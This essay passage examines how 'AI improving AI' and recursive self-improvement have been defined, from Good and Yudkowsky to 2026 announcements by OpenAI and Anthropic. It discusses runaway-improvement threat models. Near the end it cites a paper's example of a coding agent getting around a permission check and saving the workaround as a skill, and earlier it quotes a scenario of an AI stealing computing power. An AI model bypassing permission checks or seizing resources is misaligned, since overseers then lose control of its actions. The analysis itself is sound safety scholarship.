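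Yampolskiy groups even more ideas together. At the start of his paper, he presents Good, Minsky and von Neumann as echoing Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that programmers should simulate a child's mind and then educate it. All four expected something very capable to develop from a simpler start, but in different ways. In the passages he quotes, Turing describes people teaching a machine, Good describes machines designing machines, Minsky describes a program improving itself, and von Neumann describes machines producing more complex machines.

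### Computers doing the research

In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) summarized his case by noting that computing speeds were doubling every two years and asking, "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?"

The blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* reproduces his answer. He started with the claim that computing speed doubles every two years, changed it to every two years of work, and then to every two *subjective* years of work. Counting the years as the AIs experience them leads to the speed explosion that Chalmers quotes. By Yudkowsky's figures, computers would match the human brain in 2021.

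The AIs in this argument design faster chips and then run on them, which speeds them up but leaves their minds otherwise unchanged. None of them rewrites its own code or designs a better mind. Of the three processes, this is closest to research contribution, except that the AIs seem to have taken over the whole job. The slogan sounds like Good's argument, but it doesn't require the more intelligent successor he described or Minsky's model of the self.

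In December 2008, Yudkowsky clearly distinguished computers that help researchers from computers that *are* the researchers. He wrote at the end of *Sustained Strong Recursion* that "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers". He gave no account of the cases in between, where computers do half of the research and people do the rest.

### Merging on purpose

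That sentence is good evidence that early writers could tell these processes apart. Yudkowsky spent much of the 2008 debate insisting on a narrow meaning of recursion, against people who wanted it to cover farming and office computers. Hanson wanted a broad meaning.

Hanson had opened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. One type of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second, and tools can form a loop in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. UberTool plans to find an unusually good loop, keep its improvements secret and repeat the loop until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

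Of the people Hanson knew, Engelbart had come closest to trying UberTool. Engelbart saw early on what computer tools would look like, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team then dispersed. Hanson thought Engelbart had enough foresight, but that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He then asked why a single AI that improves itself should be any more plausible than UberTool.

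In arguing about the word, Hanson and Yudkowsky were largely arguing about which evidence to use. If an AI that rewrites itself is another case of tools improving tools, then the whole history of tools is evidence about it, and that history is discouraging. If it is a different process, because it changes the machinery of thought, which no tool has ever done, then that history is much weaker evidence.

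Yudkowsky's definitions weren't always narrow, though. Early in the debate he suggested "recursivity" as one reason a competitor might pull far ahead, and defined it as the speed at which a competitor's output becomes "a resource input or a variant structure". Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood it. The definition covers all three processes, because better tools would count as a resource input, and a rewritten program or a successor would count as a variant structure.

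By 2013 Yudkowsky clearly distinguished two scenarios. In the first, which he attributed roughly to Hanson, AI improves mainly because the whole world economy contributes to AI research. Any one AI's "internal self-improvement" adds only a tiny fraction of the improvement, and growth speeds up gradually. In the second, which he found more likely, one AI improves itself by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computing power. It can do this quickly because it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

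### Bostrom's crossover

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the "crossover" as the point beyond which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by people's work on it. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, quotes this definition. Before the crossover, AI at most contributes to research that people lead, and afterwards those roles are reversed.

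This distinction is useful because it allows for a long period in which both sides contribute. But it depends on dividing the credit between them, which is often impossible. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes to a training method, and engineers pick out the ten that work. The improvement required both the proposals and the selection, so either side could be credited with all of it. Counting hours of work would favour the AI, while counting decisions might favour the engineers.

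The crossover is also separate from the strength of the feedback. An AI could drive nearly all of its own improvement, but with a feedback factor of 0.5 the process would still die out.

*Superintelligence 6* also questions how a project would reach the crossover, the point where it drives most of its own improvement. The guide summarizes Bostrom's argument as saying that people become interested in a promising project, which then grows until it reaches that point. It objects that people become interested in projects all the time, and those projects don't grow to rival the rest of the world as a source of the things they need. It asks for a rough idea of how fast the project would grow and where the crossover would be, and finds Bostrom's case too qualitative to provide either.

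### Yampolskiy's distinctions

The most systematic of the early attempts came a year later. Yampolskiy sorted self-improving software into three levels:

- **Modification** changes the code without making the program any better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves like this to hide from security software.
- **Weak self-improvement** tunes a program to its task. It soon meets diminishing returns and is unlikely to replace the basic algorithm with a fundamentally better one.
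- **Recursive self-improvement** replaces the algorithm itself, more than once, and each new version is better at making the next. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015.

These levels measure how deep a change goes, not whether people help make it, so he used a second pair of terms for that distinction. In direct recursive improvement, the system makes every modification itself. Indirect improvement includes work by teams of people and AI. He thought a limited version of it was already happening in computer science, as researchers used steadily better software tools to build better AI.

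He then expressed doubt about his own category, writing that since the scientists themselves "remain unenhanced", "we can't really talk about self-improvement". Vinge would have disagreed, because he treated a person and a workstation as a team that improves whenever the workstation does. Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on whether the tools are part of the team, and neither writer offered a way to decide that.

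Yampolskiy also noticed that self-rewriting can turn into successor design. After enough rounds, a program may have replaced most of its original code, making it unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, so he suggested reading the "S" in RSI as "source-code". He wrote that such a program is really trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

Unlike others, he didn't count buying more memory as recursive improvement, because it makes a system faster but no better at improving itself. Inventing a better type of memory would count. By this rule, Good's selfish machine, which improves by growing larger, isn't improving itself recursively. Neither is the AI Yudkowsky described in 2013 during the hours when it is only buying computing power.

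He merged the processes again in one place, and this damaged his argument. He offered a short proof that a program can't deliberately make itself able to solve a problem it couldn't solve before. He reasoned that if the program can write the necessary change, then writing it is one way of solving the problem, so the program could already solve the problem. Informally, his claim was that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as that agent.

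But this reasoning counts anything the successor can do as something the designer could already do. A mediocre chess player can write a program that beats every human. You could say the programmer was always able to play that well by working through the code with pencil and paper, but a single move might take longer than a lifetime. The proof doesn't account for time, and saving time is most of what an improvement is for.

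### A machine for which the difference disappears

None of these writers explained why the distinction so often seemed unnecessary. One possible explanation, which is an inference not found in the texts, starts from Good's 1965 definition of a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.

Suppose people ask this machine to contribute to their research. It is better than they are at every part of the work, including choosing the problems and judging the results, so they have little reason to keep any part for themselves. The machine then does all the research itself and produces a successor. It could also improve itself by designing a better mind and copying its memories and goals into it. All three processes now produce a better machine that does the next round, so a writer who starts from such a machine doesn't need to say which process is at work.

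Below that level, an AI may be capable of some of these processes but not others. One AI might write excellent code but be unable to make sense of its own weights and have poor judgement about which research problems matter. It could contribute a great deal to a laboratory's work and edit its own scaffold, but it couldn't rewrite most of its own thinking or produce a successor without help. Another AI might understand its own workings very well but know nothing about manufacturing chips or managing a large training run. It could rewrite itself but would be little use to anyone building a new model.

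If this explanation is right, writers should merge the processes when they discuss very capable machines and separate them when they discuss weaker ones. The texts fit this fairly well. Minsky separated them when he turned to the programs of 1966. Yudkowsky did so when he discussed compilers, EURISKO and Intel, and Yampolskiy made most of his distinctions when he surveyed existing software. Vinge distinguished human teams from AI until he reached superhuman minds, then wrote only of progress in general. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter fits worst, because he expected a seed AI to start out weak but still went from the writing of "an AI" to the rewriting of "its" own functions without distinguishing the two.

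The explanation is also too strong. Even if a machine surpassed everyone at everything, the processes could still be separate, because the machine might not do everything it can. In 1962, Good imagined a selfish machine that could design its replacement but didn't want to. People could also keep the final decisions for themselves, even if the machine would decide better.

People might even keep some of the research work long after a machine had overtaken them, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose the machine can do in one hour a job that takes a person ten. If its running time is limited, that time is best used on the jobs where its advantage is greatest, with the others left to people.

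Writers may also have merged the meanings because they didn't have to be precise and short summaries leave out details. Nobody before the 2010s had an AI that was good at some parts of AI research and bad at others. A handful of texts can't show which explanation is right. Perhaps both are, since writers can easily leave a distinction out of a summary when it doesn't affect their argument.

### How much, by what measure, and with whose help

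Even the careful writers did not say how much improvement they meant. Minsky wanted a program to improve itself "substantially" and to have a "genuine" capacity for it, and said it was hard to tell how close people were to the threshold. In a 2008 post (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky), Yudkowsky admitted that it had never occurred to him that his view should produce quantitative predictions. He was willing to say that things would speed up when AI replaced human engineers, but not that the doubling time would halve.

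Five years later, Yudkowsky gave an example of what a proper answer would look like. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi supervised the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. The reaction depended on the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, which works like the feedback factor. Fermi had correctly calculated that the reaction could first sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. The average reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later.

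This was safe because about 0.6% of the neutrons from a splitting atom arrive late, and without them the factor was only 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this beforehand because he understood uranium. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood minds well enough to make a similar calculation for AI, and he hoped only to find out whether the factor would be below 1, slightly above it or far above it.

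A factor also requires a quantity to multiply, and the early texts give no good measure of intelligence. Good compared machines to lizards and babies without saying how to test the comparison. Vinge mentioned written intelligence tests, but by his own estimate a person with a workstation could already get the top score in 1993, so such a test could not show further progress. Yampolskiy suggested adapting intelligence tests for machines, then explained why this might fail. If one version of a program is better at chess and another at poker, neither is simply better. A system would also have to test versions more intelligent than itself, which he considered an unsolved problem.

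The most important omission is the human share of the work. In his 2001 slogan, Yudkowsky has AIs "doing the research" but doesn't say whether they do all of it. Suppose each doubling of computing speed takes 24 months of work, the AIs start at human speed, and people do a fixed share of every project at their usual pace, with tasks done one after another.

| Doubling | AIs do all the work | AIs do 90% | AIs do half |
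|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 12 | 13.2 | 18 |
| 3rd | 6 | 7.8 | 15 |
| 4th | 3 | 5.1 | 13.5 |
| 10th | 0.05 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Total for ten | 4 years | 5.6 years | 12 years |

When AIs do all the work, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. When people do a tenth of it, each doubling takes at least 2.4 months, so only finitely many fit into that time, although progress is still extremely fast. When people do half, each doubling takes at least a year, and ten take 12 years, compared with 20 if AIs did nothing. Most people would probably say that AIs were "doing the research" in the first two columns, and some would say the same of the third.

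## Why partial versions were hard to recognise as a threshold

In 2026, OpenAI (in February and September) and Anthropic (in June) announced that AI was helping to build their AI. Readers mostly agreed about what the AI had done, but some took the announcements as early signs of recursive self-improvement, while others saw ordinary software work or marketing.

### A model that helped to create itself

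In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (5 February 2026), OpenAI called its new coding model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's team used early versions of the model to work on later ones, so the model could contribute only after its training had begun.

Researchers used Codex to monitor the training run, find faults in it and suggest fixes. Codex also built applications that showed them how the new model's behaviour differed from older models'. Engineers used it to adapt the harness and track down bugs users had run into. When one researcher wanted to know how much more work the model got done per turn, Codex wrote simple text-matching rules, ran them over all the session logs and produced a report.

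OpenAI wrote that its team was "blown away" by how much this sped up development, but it didn't publish the time saved or Codex's share of the work.

People decided what to look into and what to do with the answers, so this was research contribution, but it also had a little of the other two processes. An agent's harness helps produce its behaviour, so a model working on its own harness is rewriting part of itself, although here it did so at the engineers' request. The later versions were presumably more capable than the early ones that helped with them, but the help consisted of looking after a training run, which is far from designing a model.

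On the same day, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests. OpenAI rated the model below its "High" level for AI self-improvement, which it defines as the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. In one test, the model had to reproduce changes that people had made to a large internal collection of code. In the other, it had to diagnose 20 real problems, each of which had delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model did about as well as its predecessor on the first test and slightly worse on the second.

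So on these tests, a model that had helped create itself was no better at that kind of work than the model before it. This is weak evidence, since there were only 20 problems and the tests left out the person who would normally work with the model. But recursion requires each system to be better than the last at making the next one, and OpenAI's own tests did not show that.

The claim appeared in headlines such as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment*. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called "Codex built itself" an overstatement, because some other software companies were already using AI to manage deployments, debug and handle test results. That describes the tasks fairly, but OpenAI was using Codex to debug Codex itself, whereas a bank that uses it to debug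 payroll software does not make Codex any better.

### Four-fifths of the code

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, on 4 June. Its best-known figure is that, as of May, Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

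Anthropic counted lines of production code that it could attribute to Claude from its records. Some of the other lines came from ordinary code generators, so people typed less than a fifth. The company's leaders had previously given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code.

The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimates comes from the same source. It was the median answer in a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

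Other results were about research. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, its best model made the code run about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is and don't translate into faster training of real models.

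In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

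Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in past work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answers and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results suggest that a model could help a researcher who is going wrong, but would often do harm if it made all the decisions.

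People at Anthropic still chose the goals, decided which results to trust and reviewed code, and Claude wrote so much code that human review had become a bottleneck. The company defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet". Even if Claude wrote all the code, it would not meet that definition while people still chose what to build.

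Reports of the announcement often switched between meanings of "AI improving AI". The headline of Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) puts AI's *help* in the future, though AI was already helping. The article quotes Clark on systems that could soon build their successors "on their own". Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* says that the fully autonomous version doesn't exist yet, and later that the feedback loop at the heart of recursive self-improvement "is already running at Anthropic". Both statements can be true, because the first is about AI designing its successors and the second is about AI contributing to research.

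The article *RSI Is the New AGI* described recursive self-improvement (RSI) as distant and gathered several sceptical reactions. Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, expected it to take longer than Anthropic did. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power. Meanwhile, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in current systems. OpenAI's president had said in April that its models wrote a share of its code similar to the share at Anthropic, so the two companies were describing much the same situation, which OpenAI called early signs of RSI and Anthropic said was not yet RSI.

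### The research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that the company had met it. The report defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

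OpenAI measured its own use of AI and found that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 hours for every hour that people in its research organisation worked. Until June, people had worked more hours in total than the agents. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that they also had much more computing power.

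An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. The total includes the hours an agent spends overnight on a dead end and the hours of four agents trying the same thing in parallel. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, which doesn't measure how many researchers those agents could replace.

Figures on success are more useful. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge from researchers' sessions whether the agents had done what they were asked. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed someone to step in at least once, and those tasks are much shorter than the "few days" in the definition. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. It says people still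 set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

This is research contribution, and OpenAI didn't claim more. It presented the figures as progress towards recursive self-improvement and wrote that it did not yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely. The headline of Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* uses the same framing. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result itself. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI" and noticed that the post never explains what the letters stand for.

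### Two rejected papers

In an independent experiment that summer, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested how far an agent could get with an open-ended research question (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They used the questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that new tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was built for.

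An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as if it had been submitted to the conference.

Both rejected it, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

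The agents were bad at deciding what to do. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested six statistics from inside the model, found that none helped, and treated this as evidence that nothing inside the model would. One reviewer called that "a huge leap". Both agents had AI systems review their drafts, and these never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

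When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model and scaffold, they saw nearly all the same problems. Still, two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had their own favoured answers, knew that an AI had written the papers.

These agents did much worse than the ones that closed 97% of the gap in Anthropic's experiment, probably because that experiment had a score. With a score, an agent can try things and keep what works, instead of having to decide what would count as an answer. Someone who saw only Anthropic's experiment could reasonably conclude that AI can already do research, and someone who saw only the rejected papers could conclude that it can't.

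The disagreement is then about how much of AI research has a score. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while great new ideas arrive years apart. If so, the agents' poor judgement would matter relatively little. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Even a small open-ended part could hold back the rest.

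### One event, several verdicts

Each of the three announcements passes as "AI improving AI" under one meaning and falls short under the others.

| | Self-rewriting | Successor design | Research contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | A little: it helped engineers adapt its harness | A little: it helped them train later versions | Yes, by an unknown amount |
| Claude's 80% of code, June | Not reported | No, by Anthropic's own account | Yes, mostly in carrying out the work |
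| OpenAI's research intern, September | Not reported | No, people still direct the research | Yes, with frequent human help |

Lermen objects to using "recursive self-improvement" for the last column. He thinks OpenAI's stated goal is automated research, while Yudkowsky in 2008 meant an AI "rewriting your own source code in RAM" (the memory a running program uses). Automated researchers may mostly do what human researchers do, such as selecting data, adjusting settings and improving training tasks. Lermen still expects this to speed up AI development substantially. He thinks it may eventually lead to self-rewriting if the automated researchers discover a kind of AI that is easier to understand.

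He is right that Yudkowsky used the term narrowly in that debate. But the warning is older than Yudkowsky's use of the term, and a company's worry about AI building its own successors is close to Good's version of the warning.

Others see a continuum. In the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which he regards as a kind of recursive self-improvement. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes AI doing more and more of the research and getting closer to full autonomy. According to the article, some leading companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any use of AI that feeds into better models, and others only to a fully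 autonomous process.

The continuum runs from people doing all the research to AI doing all of it, including designing its successors. It doesn't lead to what Lermen has in mind, because an AI could design its successors without understanding its own weights any better than its makers do. Self-rewriting in Yudkowsky's sense needs that understanding, and neither the share of code Claude writes nor the number of hours agents work is evidence about whether an AI has it.

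The term also has a meaning that doesn't fit any of the table's columns. In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* applied it to models that keep learning after their developers have finished training them. Such a model could pick up facts about its users, for example, without getting any better at AI research.

### Shares that rise without a step

Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from a few per cent to over 80% in about 15 months. There was no single point in that rise when Anthropic went from having engineers who used AI to having AI do the engineering. Even passing half, a natural place to draw a line, made no special difference, because AI writing 51 lines in every hundred is almost the same as AI writing 49.

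Equal increases in the share of research work done by AI can speed up research by very different amounts, because the work left to people limits the overall pace. A rise from 90% to 95% can have a far larger effect than a rise from 50% to 55%, but the two look the same on a chart of that share.

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure AI's share of the work, because it covers only the coding. OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. They show when agents' hours overtook people's, which looks like a threshold, but a company could reach that point early just by running more agents.

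People's role has also changed gradually. Anthropic's engineers went from writing code to directing and reviewing it, and the company expects the main question to become which experiments are worth running. At each stage people are still in charge of something that matters, so it is accurate to say that the AI isn't autonomous. In the experiment with the rejected papers, most of the collaborators had expected engineering to be an obstacle, but it wasn't, and judgement was the obstacle that remained. If research really does need every part to work, you would expect another obstacle to remain each time one is removed, though this can also look like changing the standard once it has been met.

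Full autonomy, the end point in Anthropic's definition, is clear but might be the wrong threshold to watch for. Burtsev, like Cunningham and colleagues, argues that improvement could become self-amplifying while people still direct the research. If so, "We are not there yet" could remain true for some time after the kind of runaway that Good warned about had begun.

### Why "we have always done this" is a weak answer

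People have used computers to improve computers for so long that almost any new case looks familiar. Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, points out in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that self-improving systems have existed for decades. His examples are evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps and varies its best attempts, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He says it is nonsense to think that AIs will "magically" start producing better and better AIs, because they would also need to improve their training and hardware and test themselves thoroughly in the real world.

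In May, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) used the same history to suggest the opposite. Citing a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, it said recursive self-improvement "may already be underway", since AI had been used in AI design for years. One researcher told the magazine that true self-improving systems were "right around the corner".

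The history would look much the same just before a threshold and just after it, so it can't show whether one has been crossed. In Fermi's reactor, atoms were splitting and releasing neutrons long before the 57th layer. Someone at the 50th layer could have said, correctly, that this had been going on for weeks. Whether the reaction could sustain itself depended on how many further neutrons each neutron led to, and the announcements leave out the equivalent number for AI.

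Bentley's argument about training, hardware and testing is better than his argument from history because he identifies what is missing. But it is still about a machine working entirely alone. An AI inside a company doesn't have to build its own chips if the company buys them.

Vague claims give people another reason not to pay attention. In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". Al-Sibai, in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Is Now Seeing Signs of Advanced AI Improving Itself*, notes that he gave no details and didn't define what he meant. She also points out that researchers had already demonstrated self-improving AI in limited areas, for example with a 2023 program that learned to play Minecraft by continually rewriting its own code. Without a definition, readers couldn't tell whether Meta had seen anything beyond what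 researchers had already shown.

Altman went further in July 2026 and told a podcast that the singularity had already begun. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reports in *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?* that the computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted Altman believed this himself. Bostrom thought recursive self-improvement was only just beginning, because current systems can't keep learning. The article also describes critics who complain that the industry uses the same name for AI that improves towards goals and tests set by people, which exists, and AI that decides for itself how to improve.

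### Would a better definition have helped?

Even if everyone had agreed to watch for the moment when the feedback factor passed 1, they would have had trouble recognising it, because values just below and just above 1 have similar effects at first. Confusion over meanings may therefore not be the main reason the threshold was hard to recognise.

They would also have lacked the data. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders can see what leading companies do only through what the companies publish, so the most advanced work is especially hard to see. Their survey uses Anthropic's account of the stages of automation as a framework, but they decline to treat it as evidence.

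Even what companies announce may be missing from their formal reports. In July, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues looked for this in the 81-page system card and found no mention of it. (Because Luna is the weaker model, this wouldn't count as successor design anyway.)

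Letting independent researchers in doesn't fully solve the problem. METR later had extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up work there, but Anthropic removed a good deal of data from the public version. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that some readers thought the missing data left the result with too little support, while others thought Anthropic's growing spending on computing power could explain its progress.

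Financial incentives also made such claims harder to judge. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, published its June warning while preparing to sell shares to the public. Recursive Superintelligence, a company that promises AI that does AI research, raised $650 million in May. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

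A company gains commercially from calling its product a breakthrough, but a breakthrough in self-improvement could also bring stricter safeguards or regulation. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as having helped to create itself, but when deciding which safeguards the model needed, it said the model wasn't highly capable at self-improvement. Both statements could be true, so OpenAI could choose the meaning of self-improvement that suited each purpose. Marketing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the companies also published unflattering figures, such as how often OpenAI's agents needed help.

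Readers of Anthropic's post all saw the same 80% figure, but they still disagreed about whether the loop was already running or a distant prospect. The different meanings, rather than secrecy, can explain that disagreement. Secrecy matters more once you choose a meaning and try to apply it. For example, the three announcements don't contain the figures needed to tell whether better models are speeding up research enough to sustain the process.

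OpenAI's "High" level suggests that a clearer definition helps. The company had said what ability would count and had tests for it, so it could give a definite answer on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders still had to trust that the tests were good and that OpenAI had run them properly, but they knew what the company was claiming.

### The people who signed

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of major AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Kyunghyang Shinmun lists among them Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and OpenAI chief research officer Mark Chen. By 31 July the statement had 1,319 signatures. The signatories worried that signs might emerge that AI was outgrowing people's ability to supervise it or greatly accelerating the automation of research.

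This statement is the best evidence that the threshold wasn't so hard to recognise. These people could see data that outsiders couldn't, they worked for competing companies, and some had helped set their companies' direction. The statement is hard to dismiss as an advertisement for any one company, though a warning about how powerful AI is becoming could be good publicity for all of them.

But the signers were warning about something that might happen, not agreeing that it had. The statement also covered two worries, so one person could sign because they expected AI to take over research within a year, and another only because they thought safety checks were falling behind. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of the companies' staff agreed, or which of the three processes they had in mind.

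Experts had already agreed on the risk in similarly vague terms. In a 2025 survey that Semafor describes, 23 of 25 thought an intelligence explosion could follow once AI took over AI research, and 20 considered the danger both serious and pressing. They could hold these views without agreeing on how much automation an explosion would take.

People at the companies could also act on the worry before settling the definition. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI announced its research intern. At the time, the company's own figures still showed people setting the priorities and stepping in on most of the longer tasks.

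## Later definitions and measurable thresholds

By 2026 several groups had tried to define exactly what would count as AI improving AI. Researchers categorized the kinds of improvement. The companies that build the most capable models wrote thresholds into their safety policies. In September, Anthropic quantified how much of its research Claude was leading.

### Sorting the kinds of improvement

The simplest way to divide up "AI improving AI" is by what gets improved. An agent can improve the scaffold around a model without changing the model. AI can speed up the research that produces new models. Or a model might one day understand its own weights well enough to redesign them.

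This splits self-rewriting into two categories, because the label covers both editing a scaffold and redesigning weights. Successor design has no category of its own. It counts as research if an AI trains a new model in the ordinary way, but it is closer to a model redesigning itself if the AI designs a new kind of mind from scientific principles, even though the result is a separate system.

Improving an agent's scaffold, the software around its model, is easy to observe and already happens. It could make the agent dangerous without runaway self-improvement. A model redesigning its own weights is hard to forecast because nobody knows what abilities it would need or how fast the process would go.

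The distinction between improving a scaffold and doing research is weaker. Improving a scaffold also takes computing power, data, ideas and time for testing, which are the things that are supposed to make research slow. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only its scaffold, and 80 rounds still took about two weeks. These bottlenecks are usually smaller for scaffolds, since testing one doesn't require pre-training a new model.

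Chen and colleagues also sort papers first by what gets better. Most of their 1,250 papers fall into four groups, and the other 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour while in use | An agent revises its answers or rewrites its scaffold | 393 |
| The model, through training | A model learns from data it generated | 340 |
| The evaluator | A model gets better at judging answers | 318 |
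| AI research itself | An agent proposes and runs experiments | 139 |

They then group the papers by who checks the improvement. In the first group, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic test scores the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In the third, which they call a closed loop, the system produces, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers are in the second group.

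Chen and colleagues reserve the term open-ended recursive self-improvement for a system that closes the loop and also changes the standard or the machinery by which it improves. If the system only raises its score on a fixed test that somebody else supplied, they call the process "bounded self-refinement" and expect it to level off. By that definition the Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded, because it is scored on fixed tests that people supplied.

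This threshold is sensible if the worry is that people will lose control of what counts as better. It works less well as a warning of an intelligence explosion, because Good's machines could all be judged by the same test, such as designing the best possible designer, and still far surpass human intelligence. Progress on a fixed test levels off soon only if the best possible score is close to the current one.

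The survey also gives a reason to doubt that researchers will keep making these systems more autonomous just because they can. Language models are poor at correcting their own reasoning unaided, so almost every new system in the survey uses an external check, such as running the code or consulting a solver. Chen and colleagues describe this as a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable.

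Other definitions depend on whether a change lasts. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local improvement, persistent adaptation and recursive development. Suppose a coding agent finds a way around a permission check. This is local improvement if the agent doesn't keep the workaround after the task, and persistent adaptation if it saves the workaround as a skill and uses it again. Recursive development begins when the agent changes how it finds or approves later improvements, for example by rewriting its rule for which skills to save.

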